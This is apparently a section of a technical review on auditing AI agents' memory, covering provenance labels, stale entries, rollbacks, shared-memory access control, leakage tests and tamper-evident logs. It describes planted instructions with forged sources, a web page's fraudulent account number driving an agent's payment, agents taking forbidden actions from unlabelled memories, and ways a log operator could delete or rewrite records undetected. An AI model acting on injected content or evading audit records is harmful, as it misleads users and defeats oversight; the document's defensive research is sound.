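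Their test uses 350 pairs of histories based on customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and telecom companies. In one history of each pair, the user states a fact or makes a decision. In the other, the same claim comes only from a source that could not authorise its later use, such as a tool result, an outside document or the assistant's own suggestion. Seven models turned these histories into memories under seven sets of writing instructions. The researchers adapted five of these sets from the memory systems Mem0 (two versions), LangMem, Graphiti and Letta, but did not test the complete products.

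In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one claim ended up with more authority than its source had, and the remaining combination stored none of the unauthorised claims. But averaged over all combinations, only 17.8% of the unauthorised claims gained authority, while 8.2% kept their limits and 74.0% never reached memory. Of the claims that did reach memory, about two-thirds lost their limits, which is the more useful figure for an auditor looking at an existing entry. Models also varied widely, from an average of 5.2% for GPT-5.5 to 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though GPT-5.5's figure was low largely because it stored few of these claims.

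Forgetting may hide how readily models give a claim more authority than it originally had. When the researchers told models to store the claim, the share of claims that gained authority rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. A further instruction to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and any endorsement reduced it to 9.9%.

The lost limits changed what agents did. With memories stripped of their source, models took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases and the corresponding permitted action in 49.4%, so they effectively did not distinguish between the two. Mentioning the source in the text of the memory lowered the rate of forbidden actions to 40.5%. Storing a correct label separately lowered it to 5.8%, and using both the label and the mention lowered it to 2.7%.

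Real systems have to work out the labels themselves. In a complete pipeline where a model identified each memory's source, forbidden actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, while successful permitted actions went from 139 to 140. The test covered only one pipeline, in which a single model both wrote the memories and acted on them. Its simple policy treated anything the user said as authorised and anything from a tool as unauthorised, so it would not distinguish Tom from Maria.

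To make these upgrades easy to find, a consolidation record should link each merged entry to its sources and show the labels on both. A program can then flag any merged entry whose label permits more than its sources did. Giving every merged entry the most restrictive label among its sources is safer but can make memory useless. Zhan and colleagues tried a version of this that applied the most restrictive label in the whole history, and it cut both forbidden and permitted actions to 5.1%. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately.

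### Outdated and deleted entries

A memory entry from a reliable source can become wrong when the facts change. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated this with a series of tasks in which the correct tool changed partway through. After a complete reversal, the success rate was 21.0% with a memory that kept every entry available for recall, 30.9% with no memory, and 95.0% with their system, TEPA, which withdraws contradicted entries.

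A fixed program, not a language model, chose the actions in that simulation, so its figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how an agent would perform. The researchers also had a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, answer questions about facts that had been updated. It scored 58.3% when old entries remained available, and 89.0% with either TEPA or the simpler rule of keeping the newest value. On questions that required combining several facts, it scored only 4.0% with TEPA.

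TEPA gives each entry a key, which identifies its subject, and a value. It then counts confirmations *s* and contradictions *f*, and estimates the chance that the entry is still valid as

(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2).

TEPA withdraws a memory entry if its score falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. An entry with 20 confirmations would need 49 contradictions to fall that low, so a second rule uses only recent results and can act after about three. Withdrawn entries go to an archive that the agent doesn't search but an auditor can.

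Zhou and colleagues call the design that performed worse "append-only memory", which could mislead readers who know that audit logs should be append-only. The harm comes from letting the agent recall old entries, not from keeping a record of them.

The newest entry isn't always the right one. In the events team's case, the fraudulent account number was newer than the genuine one. The record of a replacement should therefore include both entries and their authority labels, so that an auditor can see when, for example, a web page has overridden a signed contract.

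When somebody deletes an entry, the log needs a tombstone, which is a record that the entry existed and was deleted. If the tombstone also lists the summaries and other entries that drew on the deleted entry, the auditor can check whether the deleted information survives elsewhere. The tombstone doesn't have to contain the deleted text.

### Restoring an earlier state

A rollback can return the agent's files to Monday's version while its memory still holds Tuesday's notes. The harness should record which versions of the memory, transcript and environment it restored, and list the emails and payments that the rollback could not undo.

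The server that runs the model can also retain leftovers from discarded text, because it may cache intermediate calculations to avoid repeating them. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of seven families of open-weight models in which a cache left over from an abandoned branch changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. An auditor reading the prompt would have found nothing wrong, because the discarded text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case.

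Shah and Kathrotia expect this problem mainly where a server keeps a session open across the rollback. An organisation that runs its own server can log the cache's ID with the rollback. Customers of commercial models often can't see the cache, and those who can't should at least record that in the log.

### Snapshots or a log of changes

An organisation can preserve the history of its agent's memory by copying the whole store at intervals, known as taking snapshots, or by recording each change. Snapshots are simple to make and compare, but they miss anything that happens in between. If the agent stored a wrong account number at 10:03, used it at 10:42 and corrected it at 16:00, a nightly snapshot would not contain the error. Snapshots also show that an entry changed, but not who changed it.

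An event log records every write, merge and deletion in order. An auditor can reconstruct what memory contained at a given moment by starting from an earlier known state and applying each recorded change up to that moment. *Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent system that works this way. It stores its memory in append-only text files and, at startup, rebuilds its current state from up to 30 days of records by default.

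*ChronoMem* (2026) combines an event log with snapshots of the whole memory. The snapshots use more storage, but they make restoring an old version faster than replaying a long log. After a rollback, the agent can read only the restored version, but the log still keeps the events that came after that version.

A replay is faithful only if the log contains the text each model produced, because running a summariser again may give different wording. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores model and tool responses, so it can reproduce a run exactly without calling a model again. *L3M* (2026) computes everything the model sees from its log, so an auditor could rebuild the prompt behind a particular tool call. *L3M* acknowledges that a crash can still leave an outside action without a recorded result, as with the interrupted deposit payment.

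An event log also misses changes that bypass it, such as an administrator's direct edits to the database. Keeping snapshots as well as the log can expose these changes. If replaying the log up to midnight gives a different result from the midnight snapshot, either something changed memory without leaving a record or the logging software has a fault.

### Files, vector databases and hidden profiles

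How easily an auditor can recover old memory also depends on where the agent keeps it. Plain text files under version control are the easiest to inspect, because a tool such as Git stores successive versions and shows what changed between them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps its memory in files for a user, a project or an organisation, so a file's location shows which of these it applies to. But version control does not record when the agent read a file. It also combines all edits between two saved versions into one change and may attribute them to the harness's account.

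Many agents use a vector database instead. It represents each text as a list of numbers and returns the entries whose numbers are closest to those of the query, so a search for "deposit" can find a note about an "advance payment". The results depend on the other entries in the store and on the model that produced the numbers. If either has changed, repeating Tom's query a month later may return different notes, so the auditor needs the original recall record. *ESAA-Conversational* (2026) treats the event log as the authoritative record, and anything built for searching, such as a vector index, as a copy that the system can rebuild from the log.

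Profiles that a provider's software compiles about a user are the hardest to audit. Ding and colleagues reviewed the public documentation of several assistants. ChatGPT's users can view and delete saved memories, but removing the same information from chats, files and connected apps takes separate steps. Users of Microsoft's Copilot can ask it what it remembers, but they get a model-generated answer rather than a history of the entries. The documentation rarely describes a way to trace a derived memory to its origin. Providers may keep better records internally, but an outside auditor would have to request them.

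### Testing which records reveal a fault

Shah and Kathrotia's experiment with planted faults, mentioned earlier, is the most direct test of whether these extra records help. Their harness recorded eight kinds of transfer, including tool results entering the context and tasks passing to sub-agents. The 120 harmless runs included approved payments or similar actions, compactions and clean rollbacks. The 120 faulty runs contained 20 of each of these kinds:

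- hidden instructions in outside content, with a forged source
- a user's constraint dropped or reworded away in compaction
- authority lost in consolidation
- an old approval reused after a rollback
- a rollback that left the model server's cache in place
- a sub-agent with excessive permissions or untrusted data

They then compared how well different sets of records revealed the faults.

| Records available | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Exact faulty step found |
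|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Transfer records, fixed rules only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry-style spans revealed eight more faults than the tool-call log but also raised false alarms on 42 harmless runs. The spans had no lasting record of approvals, so approved actions looked suspicious.

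Fixed rules applied to the transfer records caught 110 faults and missed ten. In all ten, a summary had kept every identifier but lost a constraint through rewording. The full scheme, which adds checks by a model, caught eight of those ten.

The researchers also removed groups of fields and measured how often they could still find the exact step that went wrong. Removing the source links reduced accuracy the most, roughly halving it. Removing the approval and cache details reduced it to 65.0%, and removing the before-and-after comparison of rewritten text reduced it to 83.3%. They did not report how these removals affected detection, so an auditor without source links might still be able to tell that something went wrong, but not where.

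Recording added little overhead. Across 20,000 operations, seven of the eight kinds of record took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds. The eighth, compaction, took 81.6 microseconds because the harness compared identifiers before and after. The average record was 524 bytes, so a thousand transfers produce about half a megabyte. These figures exclude the model-based checks and the storage of full transcripts, which are likely to account for most of the overhead. Screenshots could add hundreds of megabytes or more per thousand transfers.

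Shah and Kathrotia built the detector, the faults and the records themselves, so these figures show which fields matter for which faults, but not how the scheme would perform in ordinary use. The detector raised no false alarms in 120 runs, but that is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%. At that rate, an agent with 10,000 runs a day would produce about 250 false alarms.

### What current memory software leaves out

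Ding and colleagues tested whether memory software keeps the information an auditor would need. In their pilot, AOEP-v0, they fed a system a series of events such as a deletion request, a withdrawn permission, a conflict between two users or an instruction from an untrusted source. They then asked neutral questions about the resulting state and scored the answers with fixed rules.

The scoring separates 15 duties, such as recording a deletion or reporting which permissions are current, from 41 prohibitions, such as not revealing deleted information. A combined score would reward a system that remembers nothing, because it can't reveal anything.

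| System | Duties met (of 15) | Prohibitions respected (of 41) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program that applies the protocol's rules | 15 | 41 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |
| Recent events as plain text | 7 | 40 |
| All events in the prompt | 7 | 40 |
| Vector search | 7 | 40 |
| Imitation of Mem0 that extracts facts | 4 | 38 |
| Mem0 software package | 3 | 36 |

The three systems that stored the original text did equally well, although they retrieved it differently. They could usually answer questions about what had been said or deleted, but they failed to report which permissions were current, block an action based on an outdated permission, flag a conflict between users or log a rollback. None had a field for this information. The protocol gives permissions a version number that increases whenever they change, so a program can check whether an action relied on an old version.

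Extracting facts worsened the results because it discarded the structure around each event. In two test cases, the memories that the Mem0 package retrieved included a deleted billing address and an address that an attacker had planted. Ding and colleagues stress that they tested one local configuration and are not ranking the product.

The main tests used a 7-billion-parameter model to answer the questions, and a further comparison used models with at most 8 billion parameters. A frontier model with every event in its prompt might work out more of the answers. For an audit, though, an answer inferred afterwards is weaker evidence than a field the software filled in at the time.

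The reference program's perfect score shows only that the duties are achievable, since the program follows the rules that the test checks. Ding and colleagues did not add a permission counter, a deletion record and a source label to Mem0 and rerun the test, so it is unclear whether adding these fields would be enough for software that extracts facts, or whether extraction would lose information that the fields could not restore.

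## Attributing and limiting entries in shared memory

In a private chat, Maria tells the events assistant that she would pay the florist up to €3,000 but hopes to pay less, and the assistant saves this. A week later, the florist joins a group chat with Tom and the assistant and asks what the team's budget is. The assistant must not use the saved figure, even though it is correct and highly relevant.

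When several people or agents share a memory store, an auditor has to distinguish four parties for each entry, which is rarely necessary when an agent has a single user. The writer is the agent or program that created the entry, and the principal is whoever the writer was acting for. The intended audience is everyone the principal expected to see the entry, and the readers are those whose sessions later retrieve it. For example, the assistant wrote both the florist's budget and note 212, the entry with the wrong account number. The budget came from Maria and was for her alone, while note 212 came from Priya's session, was for the whole team, and reached Tom.

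According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), current multi-agent frameworks either share all memory or give each agent a store that no other agent can open. Sharing everything would expose Maria's budget, while separate stores would hide her approval rule from the sessions that need it.

### Four failures

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways shared memory fails. The examples here come from the events team.

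- Disclosure outside the scope: the assistant retrieves Maria's budget in the group chat, and the florist learns it.
- Outdated copies: Priya lowers the guest count from 120 to 90, but the sub-agent that handles catering keeps ordering for 120.
- Unresolved contradictions: one entry states that the Riverside Hall has step-free access and another that it has none, and a search may return either.
- Loss of the source: an entry states that the caterer agreed to a 10% discount, but nobody can find out who recorded this or where it came from.

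Losing an entry's source makes the other failures harder to repair, because nobody can tell which of two contradictory entries to trust. Some designs make this loss likely. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a workspace that colleagues can load into their own sessions, with separate rights for owners, editors and viewers. The workspace keeps settings, generated code and a version history, but no transcripts or tool-call logs. An auditor could see that an instruction changed between versions, but would need another record to learn why.

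### Private and shared tiers

Collaborative Memory, which Rezazadeh and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps private and shared entries in separate tiers. *AIM* (2026) describes the system's permissions as a graph linking users and agents. These permissions can change over time, and each stored fragment carries a tag for its origin (Liu, *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, 2026).

An auditor can use such a graph to find which entries Tom's session could have read on a particular day, but only if the operator kept the earlier versions. The current graph alone would not show a permission that Tom held in week two and lost in week four.

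A person or program also has to choose the tier for each entry. *AIM* automates this by classifying entries as private or shared. If the classifier puts Maria's budget in the shared tier, the permission check will disclose it even when working correctly. The log should therefore record who or what chose each entry's tier.

### Scoped retrieval and recorded replacement

MemClaw, a hosted memory service, stores each entry with its writing agent, scope, status and links to any entry it replaced. The scope can be one agent, a group of agents or a whole customer account. Margalit and colleagues, who built the service, state the rule for retrieval as

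*w* ∈ *r* ⇒ auth(*a*, *s*, *G*).

Shared memory may return an entry to an agent only if the policies allow that agent to see entries with the entry's scope. This rule must hold for every way of reading the store, including direct requests for an entry by its ID.

An entry can also express its claim as a subject, a property and a value, such as "Riverside Hall / deposit account / 7731". If a later entry gives a different value for the same subject and property, MemClaw marks the older entry as outdated and links the new one to it. An auditor can then look up who wrote an entry, what it came from and what replaced it.

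Margalit and colleagues tested the live service on 30 May 2026 with ArgusFleet, a test program they also wrote. They were evaluating their own product and did not compare it with a competitor, but they published the event records and several unflattering results.

| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does search respect scope? | 24 agents in four groups searched for eight marked entries | 72 of 164 forbidden searches returned the entry, and 4 of 28 permitted ones missed it |
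| Do new facts reach the right agents? | Agents inside and outside a group searched for 40 new facts | 117 of 120 permitted searches found the fact, and none of 80 forbidden ones did |
| Does the service resolve contradictions? | 200 pairs of conflicting writes | It detected 98 contradictions, including all 90 where it had accepted both writes |
| Can an auditor trace an entry's origin? | 50 chains of four entries | All 50 led back to the start with the correct writers |

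The paper's abstract reports no observed leakage between groups, referring to the 80 forbidden searches for new facts. That result is hard to reconcile with the 72 disclosures, since both tests searched for entries using the entries' own wording. The test that produced the 72 disclosures used a key with authority over the whole account and relied on a filter to limit each search to one group. The filter was clearly unreliable, but an agent with its own restricted key might have seen less.

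Direct requests by ID revealed a clearer fault. An agent with a restricted key could fetch other groups' entries without permission, because the service checked only that the request came from the right customer account. The operator fixed this the next day. In a retest of that route, all 36 forbidden reads failed and all 36 permitted reads succeeded.

MemClaw handled contradictions well after accepting both entries, but it rejected 206 of the 400 writes as near-duplicates before comparing their values. Contradictory statements often differ by only one word or number. The repetitive test sentences also caused some of the rejections, and the researchers could not separate the two causes. The service could reject Priya's correction of the account number as a duplicate of the error. The wrong number would then stay current, and an auditor could learn of her attempt to fix it only from a log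 of refused writes.

The perfect score on tracing shows that MemClaw preserves the link from each entry to its parent. ArgusFleet supplied those links, so the test doesn't show whether a working agent would record the right ones. The researchers also had to keep the program below the service's limit of ten writes a second. In earlier runs, the service rejected some writes for exceeding this limit, which broke the chains.

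### Checking an entry's ancestors before an action

A correct scope on the original entry does not help if an agent summarizes the entry and leaves the scope out. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a graph that links each entry to the sources and entries it came from, and each proposed action to the entries that support it.

When an agent writes a summary, MAP-Graph limits its readers to those who could read every source with a recorded scope. If one source is open to Maria and Tom and another to Maria and Priya, only Maria may read the summary. When an agent searches, MAP-Graph removes the entries that the agent may not read and ranks the rest by

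score = relevance × path trust.

An untrusted or poisoned ancestor multiplies an entry's path trust by 0.25, a private one by 0.45 and a revoked one by 0.15. Permission is a separate filter, so high relevance cannot override a detected restriction.

MAP-Graph rechecks the supporting entries when the agent proposes an action. It requires a path trust of at least 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for a low- or medium-risk action and 0.85 for a high-risk one. It also blocks any high-risk action that relies on an entry with an untrusted, private or revoked ancestor. This rule would have stopped Tom's payment if the system had labelled the web page as untrusted and the payment as high-risk.

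The exported graph lets an auditor start from the web page and list every note, summary and action that descends from it. It also gives the scores, suspect ancestors, threshold and decision for each check. Its weak point is that missing scope labels widen access. If none of a summary's sources has a recorded scope, every agent in the task may read the summary.

Wang and colleagues compared MAP-Graph with seven alternatives on 2,700 synthetic tasks, using a 7-billion-parameter model. MAP-Graph stopped every unauthorised read they observed, while an ordinary shared vector database stopped none. An adaptation of Collaborative Memory and a control that checked only each entry's own labels both let 43.08% through, which suggests that restricted information escaped through derived entries. MAP-Graph allowed an unsafe action in 1.52% of tasks, compared with 20.81% for the best alternative.

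These numbers come from a single run, with memory cleared between tasks and the trust and permission labels provided. The adaptation reproduced Collaborative Memory's main mechanism but not the complete system.

Removing MAP-Graph's permission filter produced the most useful result for auditors. Task success rose from 94.96% to 96.00%, and unsafe actions fell to 0.04%, because agents had more information and the later check still caught most bad actions. But every observed unauthorised read now succeeded. An auditor who looked only at the agents' actions would have preferred the version without the filter.

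### Binding an entry to its audience

Liu starts from who was present. When a personal agent records something from a conversation, it labels the entry with the participants, always including the agent's owner. A later model call may receive the entry only if

*V* ⊆ *A*,

where *V* is the set of people present now and *A* is an authorised audience for the entry. The entry must also still be current. If Maria owns the agent, her private remark about the florist has an audience of one, so the assistant can't retrieve it once Tom or the florist is present. Something she said in a group chat with Tom remains available when she later talks to Tom alone.

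The system keeps an entry's audience label when it rewrites the entry. When it summarizes entries with different audiences, it can write a separate summary for each audience or one summary for the people who belong to all of them. If the sources' history is incomplete, it either writes no summary or quarantines the one it writes. It refuses to store an entry whose audience it can't determine, and it retrieves only public entries when it can't identify everybody present.

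Only an explicit grant can widen an entry's audience. Suppose Maria allows Tom to see the florist's budget and later gives Priya the same permission. The agent may discuss the budget with Tom or Priya separately, but not in a chat with both, because no single grant covers them together. An auditor can look up who was present when the agent recorded the entry, who later widened access, and which permissions applied to a given model call.

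Liu tested two implementations on 10,000 synthetic conversation histories. None of the 200,000 contexts they assembled contained a forbidden entry, while 82% of the contexts from a search without audience limits contained at least one. The design rules out such entries in principle, so the test mainly checked that the software followed the design.

The restrictions also improved retrieval. The first five results contained 97.2% of the evidence that participants were allowed to see, compared with 67.4% without them, because entries about other people no longer took up space. Searching first and then filtering the top 20 results worked equally well in this test, but the test never included enough irrelevant entries to fill all 20 places.

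Although the unrestricted search often exposed forbidden entries, only 7 of its 9,984 judged answers attributed another person's information to the person in question. A reviewer who saw only the output would have missed most of the problem, as with MAP-Graph.

The guarantee depends on the system identifying people correctly. If it mistakes the florist's email address for Priya's, it will apply the rule to the wrong person. An audience label also doesn't show whether an entry is true or whether it authorises a payment. Note 212 was for the whole team, so this design would have let Tom's session read it.

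| Design | What an auditor can look up | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative Memory | Who had access at a given time, if old permissions survive | An entry lands in the wrong tier |
| MemClaw | Who wrote an entry, its recorded origin and what replaced it | A retrieval route skips the scope check, or the duplicate filter rejects a correction |
| MAP-Graph | What descends from a source, and why a check allowed an action | The original labels are missing or wrong |
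| Audience-bound memory | Who was present, who widened access, and which permissions applied to a model call | The system misidentifies a participant |

### Independent benchmarks

In each of these tests, people evaluated their own design. Independent benchmarks measure how often information leaks among users when the model itself has to judge what to share. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) contains 265 workplace scenarios and labels each piece of information by whether the task requires it and which users can see it. For example, a scheduler may need to know that a colleague is busy at ten but not that she has a medical appointment.

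In one experiment, each user had an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding private and shared memory helped the agents gather 14 to 25 percentage points more of the information they needed, but the share of restricted information that reached the wrong user rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on how strongly the prompt stressed privacy. Inappropriate disclosures in messages between agents fell, partly because the agents sent fewer messages, so an auditor who read only the messages would have concluded that memory improved privacy.

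Every agent could read and write the whole shared store, so the experiment measured the models' judgement rather than access control. The benchmark counted a leak if it occurred in any of three runs, which gives higher rates than a single run would. The agents were cooperative and the memory lasted for only one task, so the benchmark does not cover attacks or leaks between tasks.

*GateMem* (2026) tests longer histories from hospitals, offices, schools and households, with 2,218 questions about usefulness, access and deletion. With GPT-5.4 in the hospital setting, adding access rules to an ordinary memory search cut access failures from 25.0% to 10.9%, but it also cut useful answers to legitimate questions from 64.8% to 37.1%. In the office setting, access failures fell from 29.8% to 19.9% with no loss of useful answers.

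In an analysis of a smaller model in the hospital setting, indirect requests often caused the access failures. In one case, a relative asked which of two medical charts belonged to a patient, and some systems confirmed one chart while apparently withholding the details. *GateMem* scores only the agent's response, so it would not detect a forbidden entry that reached the model but did not affect the answer.

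### Testing a store with marked entries

An organisation can run a version of ArgusFleet's leakage test on its own shared memory, with some additions for summaries and logs.

1. Create a test identity for each role, with the same kind of credentials that real users and agents have. An administrator's key may bypass the restrictions under test.
2. Under each identity, store harmless invented entries with different scopes. Give each one a unique code and an equally distinctive fact, because a summary may drop the code but keep the fact. Write down who should be able to read each entry.
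3. Try to retrieve every entry under every identity, using each available route: search, direct request by ID, export, and questions to the agent. Include indirect questions that need only a yes or no.
4. Look for the codes and facts in the retrieved entries and in the prompt, as well as in the answers. Count both forbidden reads that succeeded and permitted reads that failed, since a store that returns nothing will never leak.
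5. Trigger compaction and consolidation, withdraw some permissions, and repeat the queries.
6. Match every attempt to a log record that shows the identity, the route, the entries returned and any refusal.

Suppose six identities each store one private entry, and each tries to retrieve all six entries by search and by ID. That makes 72 attempts, of which 12 are permitted and 60 forbidden. If 4 forbidden attempts succeed, the access control has a fault. If the log contains only 66 records, the logging has a separate fault, because a real intruder could use an unrecorded route unnoticed.

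After its fix, MemClaw answered a forbidden request with "not found" so that the caller could not learn whether the entry existed. This is sensible, but the audit log should still record the refusal. Otherwise, an auditor can't distinguish an attempted intrusion from a mistyped ID.

None of the 80 forbidden searches disclosed anything, but Margalit and colleagues calculated that the true disclosure rate could still be as high as 4.6%. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) warns that low leakage in its own tests does not justify using shared memory without access controls and a privacy review. The organisation should repeat the test after any change to the model, the memory software or the permissions. Using invented entries also avoids opening colleagues' real sessions, which is subject to legal limits. False entries planted to mislead an agent are a separate problem, which belongs with the review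 of memory contents.

### Finding stores that nobody declared as memory

The marked-entry test covers only the stores that the organisation knows about. Ding and colleagues count task lists, credentials and shared workspaces as persistent state even if nobody calls them memory. More generally, information can pass from agent *i* to agent *j* through any place that *i* can write and *j* can read:

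*W*ᵢ ∩ *R*ⱼ ≠ ∅.

Here *W*ᵢ is the set of places where agent *i* can write, and *R*ⱼ is the set of places that agent *j* can read. The message board that agents used during the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 was one such place. Two sessions of the same agent count as separate agents if they serve different people.

| Place | How information can pass through it | History that may help an auditor |
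|---|---|---|
| Cache | One session stores a result and another reuses it | Often none, and entries may expire quickly |
| Code repository | Files, comments, branch names and commit messages | Saved versions and their authors, but not always who read them |
| Ticket system | Descriptions, comments and labels | Usually a history of edits for each ticket |
| Common folder | Documents, temporary files and even file names | Version history and access records, if somebody turned them on |
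| Budget sheet or calendar | Notes in cells or event descriptions | Edit history, often under a shared login |

The auditor can start an inventory by listing everything that each agent's credentials allow it to read or change. Documentation is not enough, because an agent with a general login to the company's file system may have access to folders that nobody intended it to use. The list will probably be long, and most overlaps between agents will be harmless.

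The auditor can narrow the search by using tool-call logs to find places where one agent wrote something and another later read it, starting with those that influence payments, messages or permissions. If an agent ran scripts, the operating system's records may show files that the harness never logged. Automatic copying needs a separate check, because a nightly job can copy text from a folder that only one agent can open into a search index that all of them use.

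The auditor can then place a marked entry in each important location and check whether it appears in another agent's context. If Priya's session leaves a code in a comment on the budget sheet and Tom's session later retrieves it, the sheet is acting as shared memory. The team should either separate the two sessions' access or record the sheet's reads and writes as carefully as those of the declared store.

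## Protecting the log and exposing its gaps

Suppose an outside company runs the events assistant and would rather hide how Tom's payment went wrong. It could edit the record of the payment, delete it, or have the harness log a check of the contract that never took place. Each of these breaks a different property that an auditor needs from a log:

- Integrity: nobody changed a record after the harness wrote it.
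- Completeness: no record is missing.
- Truth: each record was accurate when the harness wrote it.

Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that financial auditing standards make a similar distinction between whether recorded events happened and whether the records include every event.

Cryptography works well for detecting altered log records. It can also detect deleted records, but not ones the harness never wrote, and it can't show that a record is true.

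### A chain of three records

In a hash chain, each record carries the hash of the one before it. If *r*ᵢ is the content of record *i* and *H* is the hash function, the record's own hash is

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁).

Here are three records from Tom's session, with invented two-character hashes. Real ones are much longer, typically 64 characters.

| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
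| 1 | Recalled memory note 212 | 00 | 4c |
| 2 | Paid €1,800 to account 7731 | 4c | 9e |
| 3 | Refused payment of €2,600 to Alder Catering | 9e | b1 |

If somebody changes €1,800 to €800 in record 2, the record's hash changes from 9e to, say, 27. Replacing 9e with 27 there doesn't hide the edit, because record 3 still contains 9e as the hash of the previous record.

If they delete record 3 instead, the first two records still fit together, and nothing in the log shows that a third existed.

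They could also edit record 2 and recalculate the hashes of records 2 and 3. This produces a valid chain that ends in a different hash, say d5. Calculating a hash requires no secret, so anybody who can write to the file can do it. Only someone who kept a copy of the old final hash, b1, known as the head of the chain, will notice the change.

| Change | Does a person with only the log notice? | Does a person who also stored "3 records, head b1" notice? |
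|---|---|---|
| Edit record 2 only | Yes | Yes |
| Delete record 3 | No | Yes |
| Edit record 2 and rebuild the chain | No | Yes |
| Never record a fourth action | No | No |

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design that checks and logs an agent's tool calls on a separate machine, numbering the records and linking them in a chain. Its verification program reports the first break in the chain and whether a number is missing, a record has the wrong predecessor, or content was altered.

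### Signatures and changing keys

A digital signature makes rebuilding the log harder. The harness signs each record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder without the private key can't produce a valid replacement record. But the machine that writes the log usually holds the private key, so an intruder who takes over that machine can steal the key and re-sign the entire history.

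A log has forward integrity if a thief who steals today's key still can't forge yesterday's records. One way to achieve this is to derive a new key after every record and overwrite the old one:

*K*ᵢ₊₁ = *H*(*K*ᵢ).

The auditor keeps the first key somewhere safe and can calculate every later key from it by hashing. An intruder who breaks in at record 500 finds only the current key. Because reversing the hash is infeasible, the intruder can forge records from that point on but not earlier ones.

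A log needs a separate defence against someone deleting its most recent records. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes how an intruder can cut off the end of a log and restore an older verification tag that the system had stored in plain text. The paper's system, Nitro, which logs operating-system events, encrypts its stored tags to prevent this. It also seals each event immediately, because many loggers queue events first, which may give an intruder time to alter them.

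None of this stops a dishonest operator who has had the first key all along and can derive every later one from it.

### Merkle trees

An auditor verifying a hash chain from the start has to obtain every record and recalculate its hash, which is slow for a large log. A Merkle tree lets the auditor check one record without the others. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates this with four records. The log hashes each record, hashes those four hashes in two pairs, and then hashes the two results together to get a single top hash, which changes if any record changes.

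To prove that record 1 belongs to the tree, the operator supplies the hash of record 2 and the combined hash of records 3 and 4. The auditor hashes record 1, combines the result with these two hashes in turn, and compares the final hash with the top hash. A proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, which is about log₂ *N* hashes for *N* records, or 20 for a million records.

An auditor also needs to know that today's log extends last week's rather than replacing it. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, by Crosby and Wallach, therefore requires an untrusted log operator to prove both that individual events are still present and that the log is consistent with what others saw earlier. The paper's tree structure makes both proofs short.

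### An outside witness

All these methods work better if a witness, meaning someone outside the operator's control, regularly stores the number of records and the head of the chain or tree. Each stored pair is called a checkpoint. The witness doesn't need to see any records. *aiAuthZ* suggests putting the head in storage that prevents files from being overwritten, which is enough as long as the operator can't change that setting.

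halo-record is a small open-source example of a chain with an optional witness. It is a package by Brian Kuan that runs inside an agent and logs its tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals. It stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of raw arguments. A company that sells an agent can give the log to its customers, who can check the chain without a key or an account.

Kuan warns in the documentation that an operator who alone holds the chain could remove an embarrassing day's records and recalculate the hashes, or leave an action unrecorded, without making the chain inconsistent. Yet he also claims that such a chain proves that nobody edited or reordered the records. When he repeated this claim as brian_kuan in *Show HN*, a launch discussion on the forum Hacker News, another user asked why the operator couldn't edit a record and rebuild the chain in the same way. The three-record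 example shows that this objection is correct. A chain offers little protection against its operator until a copy of its head is outside the operator's control.

The documentation also calls the comparison with a witness a "completeness verdict", which overstates what the comparison can establish. It can detect the deletion of any record that existed at the last checkpoint, but not an action that the recorder failed to capture.

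A customer also has to trust the witness. According to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, Kuan hopes to fund the project by hosting a witness, and most early adopters are engineers and security researchers trying out the package.

Checkpoints have to be frequent, because the operator can still rewrite anything logged since the last one. If checkpoints follow a fixed schedule, a missing one is a warning sign. The operator might also show one version of the log to a customer and another to a regulator. Both versions will pass verification if the customer and regulator rely on separate witnesses that never compare checkpoints. *NovaFabric* (2026) addresses this by having a group of independent witnesses sign each checkpoint.

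### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and outside checkpoints, and measures what each contributes. For every action, the recorder stores the tool call that the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, what ran and what changed. It also stores the sources in the agent's context, the code versions and who delegated the task, but deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning.

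Each event carries the hash of the previous one. After every 100 events, the recorder builds a Merkle tree and combines its top hash *M*ₜ with the result for the previous batch:

*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ, *R*ₜ₋₁).

It then publishes *R*ₜ on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. This is called anchoring, and the ledger acts as the witness. If somebody removes a whole batch, the next batch no longer matches.

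The researchers tested the recorder on an artificial log of 10,000 events that imitated agent actions such as file edits, shell commands and database queries. They tried each kind of tampering at ten positions, including the last two events.

| Tampering | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With public anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
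| Swap events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a second version of history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

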